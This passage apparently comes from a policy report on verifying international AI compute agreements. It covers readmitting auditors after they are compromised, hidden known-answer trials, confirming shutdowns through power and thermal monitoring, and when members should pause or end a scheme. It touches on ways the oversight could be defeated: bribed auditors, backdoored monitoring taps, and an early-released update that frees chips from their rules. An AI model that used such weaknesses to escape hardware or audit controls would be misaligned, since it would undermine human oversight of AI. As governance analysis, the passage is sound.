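| Copies of everything the firm's equipment sent out | Finding out what that equipment leaked |

If the data are gone, the scheme should mark the months they covered as unverified. It should not punish a Prover for deleting records on the agreed schedule. Power readings and interviews may still reveal a large violation, but they can't restore the original verdicts.

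A replacement auditor should not depend on whatever made the old one vulnerable, such as its client, cloud company or AI model. If the compromised auditor worked for a Verifier's government, the Prover may find a neutral body easier to trust. Baker and colleagues caution that such a body takes longer to set up and lacks a major state's intelligence services. They suggest that a national office could hire citizens of third countries as interviewers.

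A firm that the Prover deceived could return to the scheme once it had an independent source of evidence. A coerced firm could return only after it was out of reach of whoever pressured it. A firm that sold its verdicts should lose its place, and any later application should require new owners and managers.

Each returning firm should also complete a trial in which its verdicts do not count. The scheme could mix in cases with known answers, without telling the firm which they are. A firm with a true error rate of 1% would have only about a 5% chance of judging 300 such cases without a mistake. A dishonest firm may behave well until the trial ends, so the scheme should continue some hidden tests afterwards.

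A state that broke the rules is harder to readmit because nobody can replace it. Aarne and Petrie point out that finding one secret data centre raises the question of whether there are others. They suggest the state could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more transparency and more intrusive inspections.

### Continue, pause or end

A scheme can continue without a member if those who remain can still outvote a liar and have a working method for each of the four verification tasks. It may have to make weaker claims. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellite images and intelligence can show the broad shape of a state's AI investments without its cooperation. These methods reveal little about individual computations, so a scheme left with only these methods can no longer confirm which models a state is running.

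Pausing the monitored activity makes sense when a violation may still be under way and waiting for an inquiry could allow too much harm. Scher and Thiergart describe how a Verifier could confirm that a data centre is off, using its power draw, knowledge of its backup generators and possibly thermal imaging. Cameras or inspectors can confirm the shutdown if the operator unplugs only some servers. A pause does not affect undeclared sites, and it also stops any other computing that shares the same power supply, so operators should keep important services away from monitored AI chips.

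An auditor can be compromised even when the Prover has followed the rules. If discovering a compromised auditor automatically caused a pause, a hostile state could stop a rival's data centre by bribing the auditor there. A pause should therefore require independent signs of a violation, and it should end on a fixed date unless the members renew it.

Members should end a scheme if its verdicts are no longer reliable and they can't repair it in time. For example, they might discover that every tap has a backdoor and that replacing the taps would take longer than a secret program needs to overtake its rivals. If they carried on, they would be restraining their own programs based on verdicts they couldn't trust. They might keep the inspections and interviews as a smaller agreement while they rebuilt the rest.

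Ending a ruleset agreement takes more preparation. The chips need new signatures to keep running, so they could lock a few months after the approvers stop meeting. Before the first chip goes into service, the members should agree on a final update that removes the restrictions and on who may release it. That update would be a valuable target, since anyone who released it early could free every chip from the rules.
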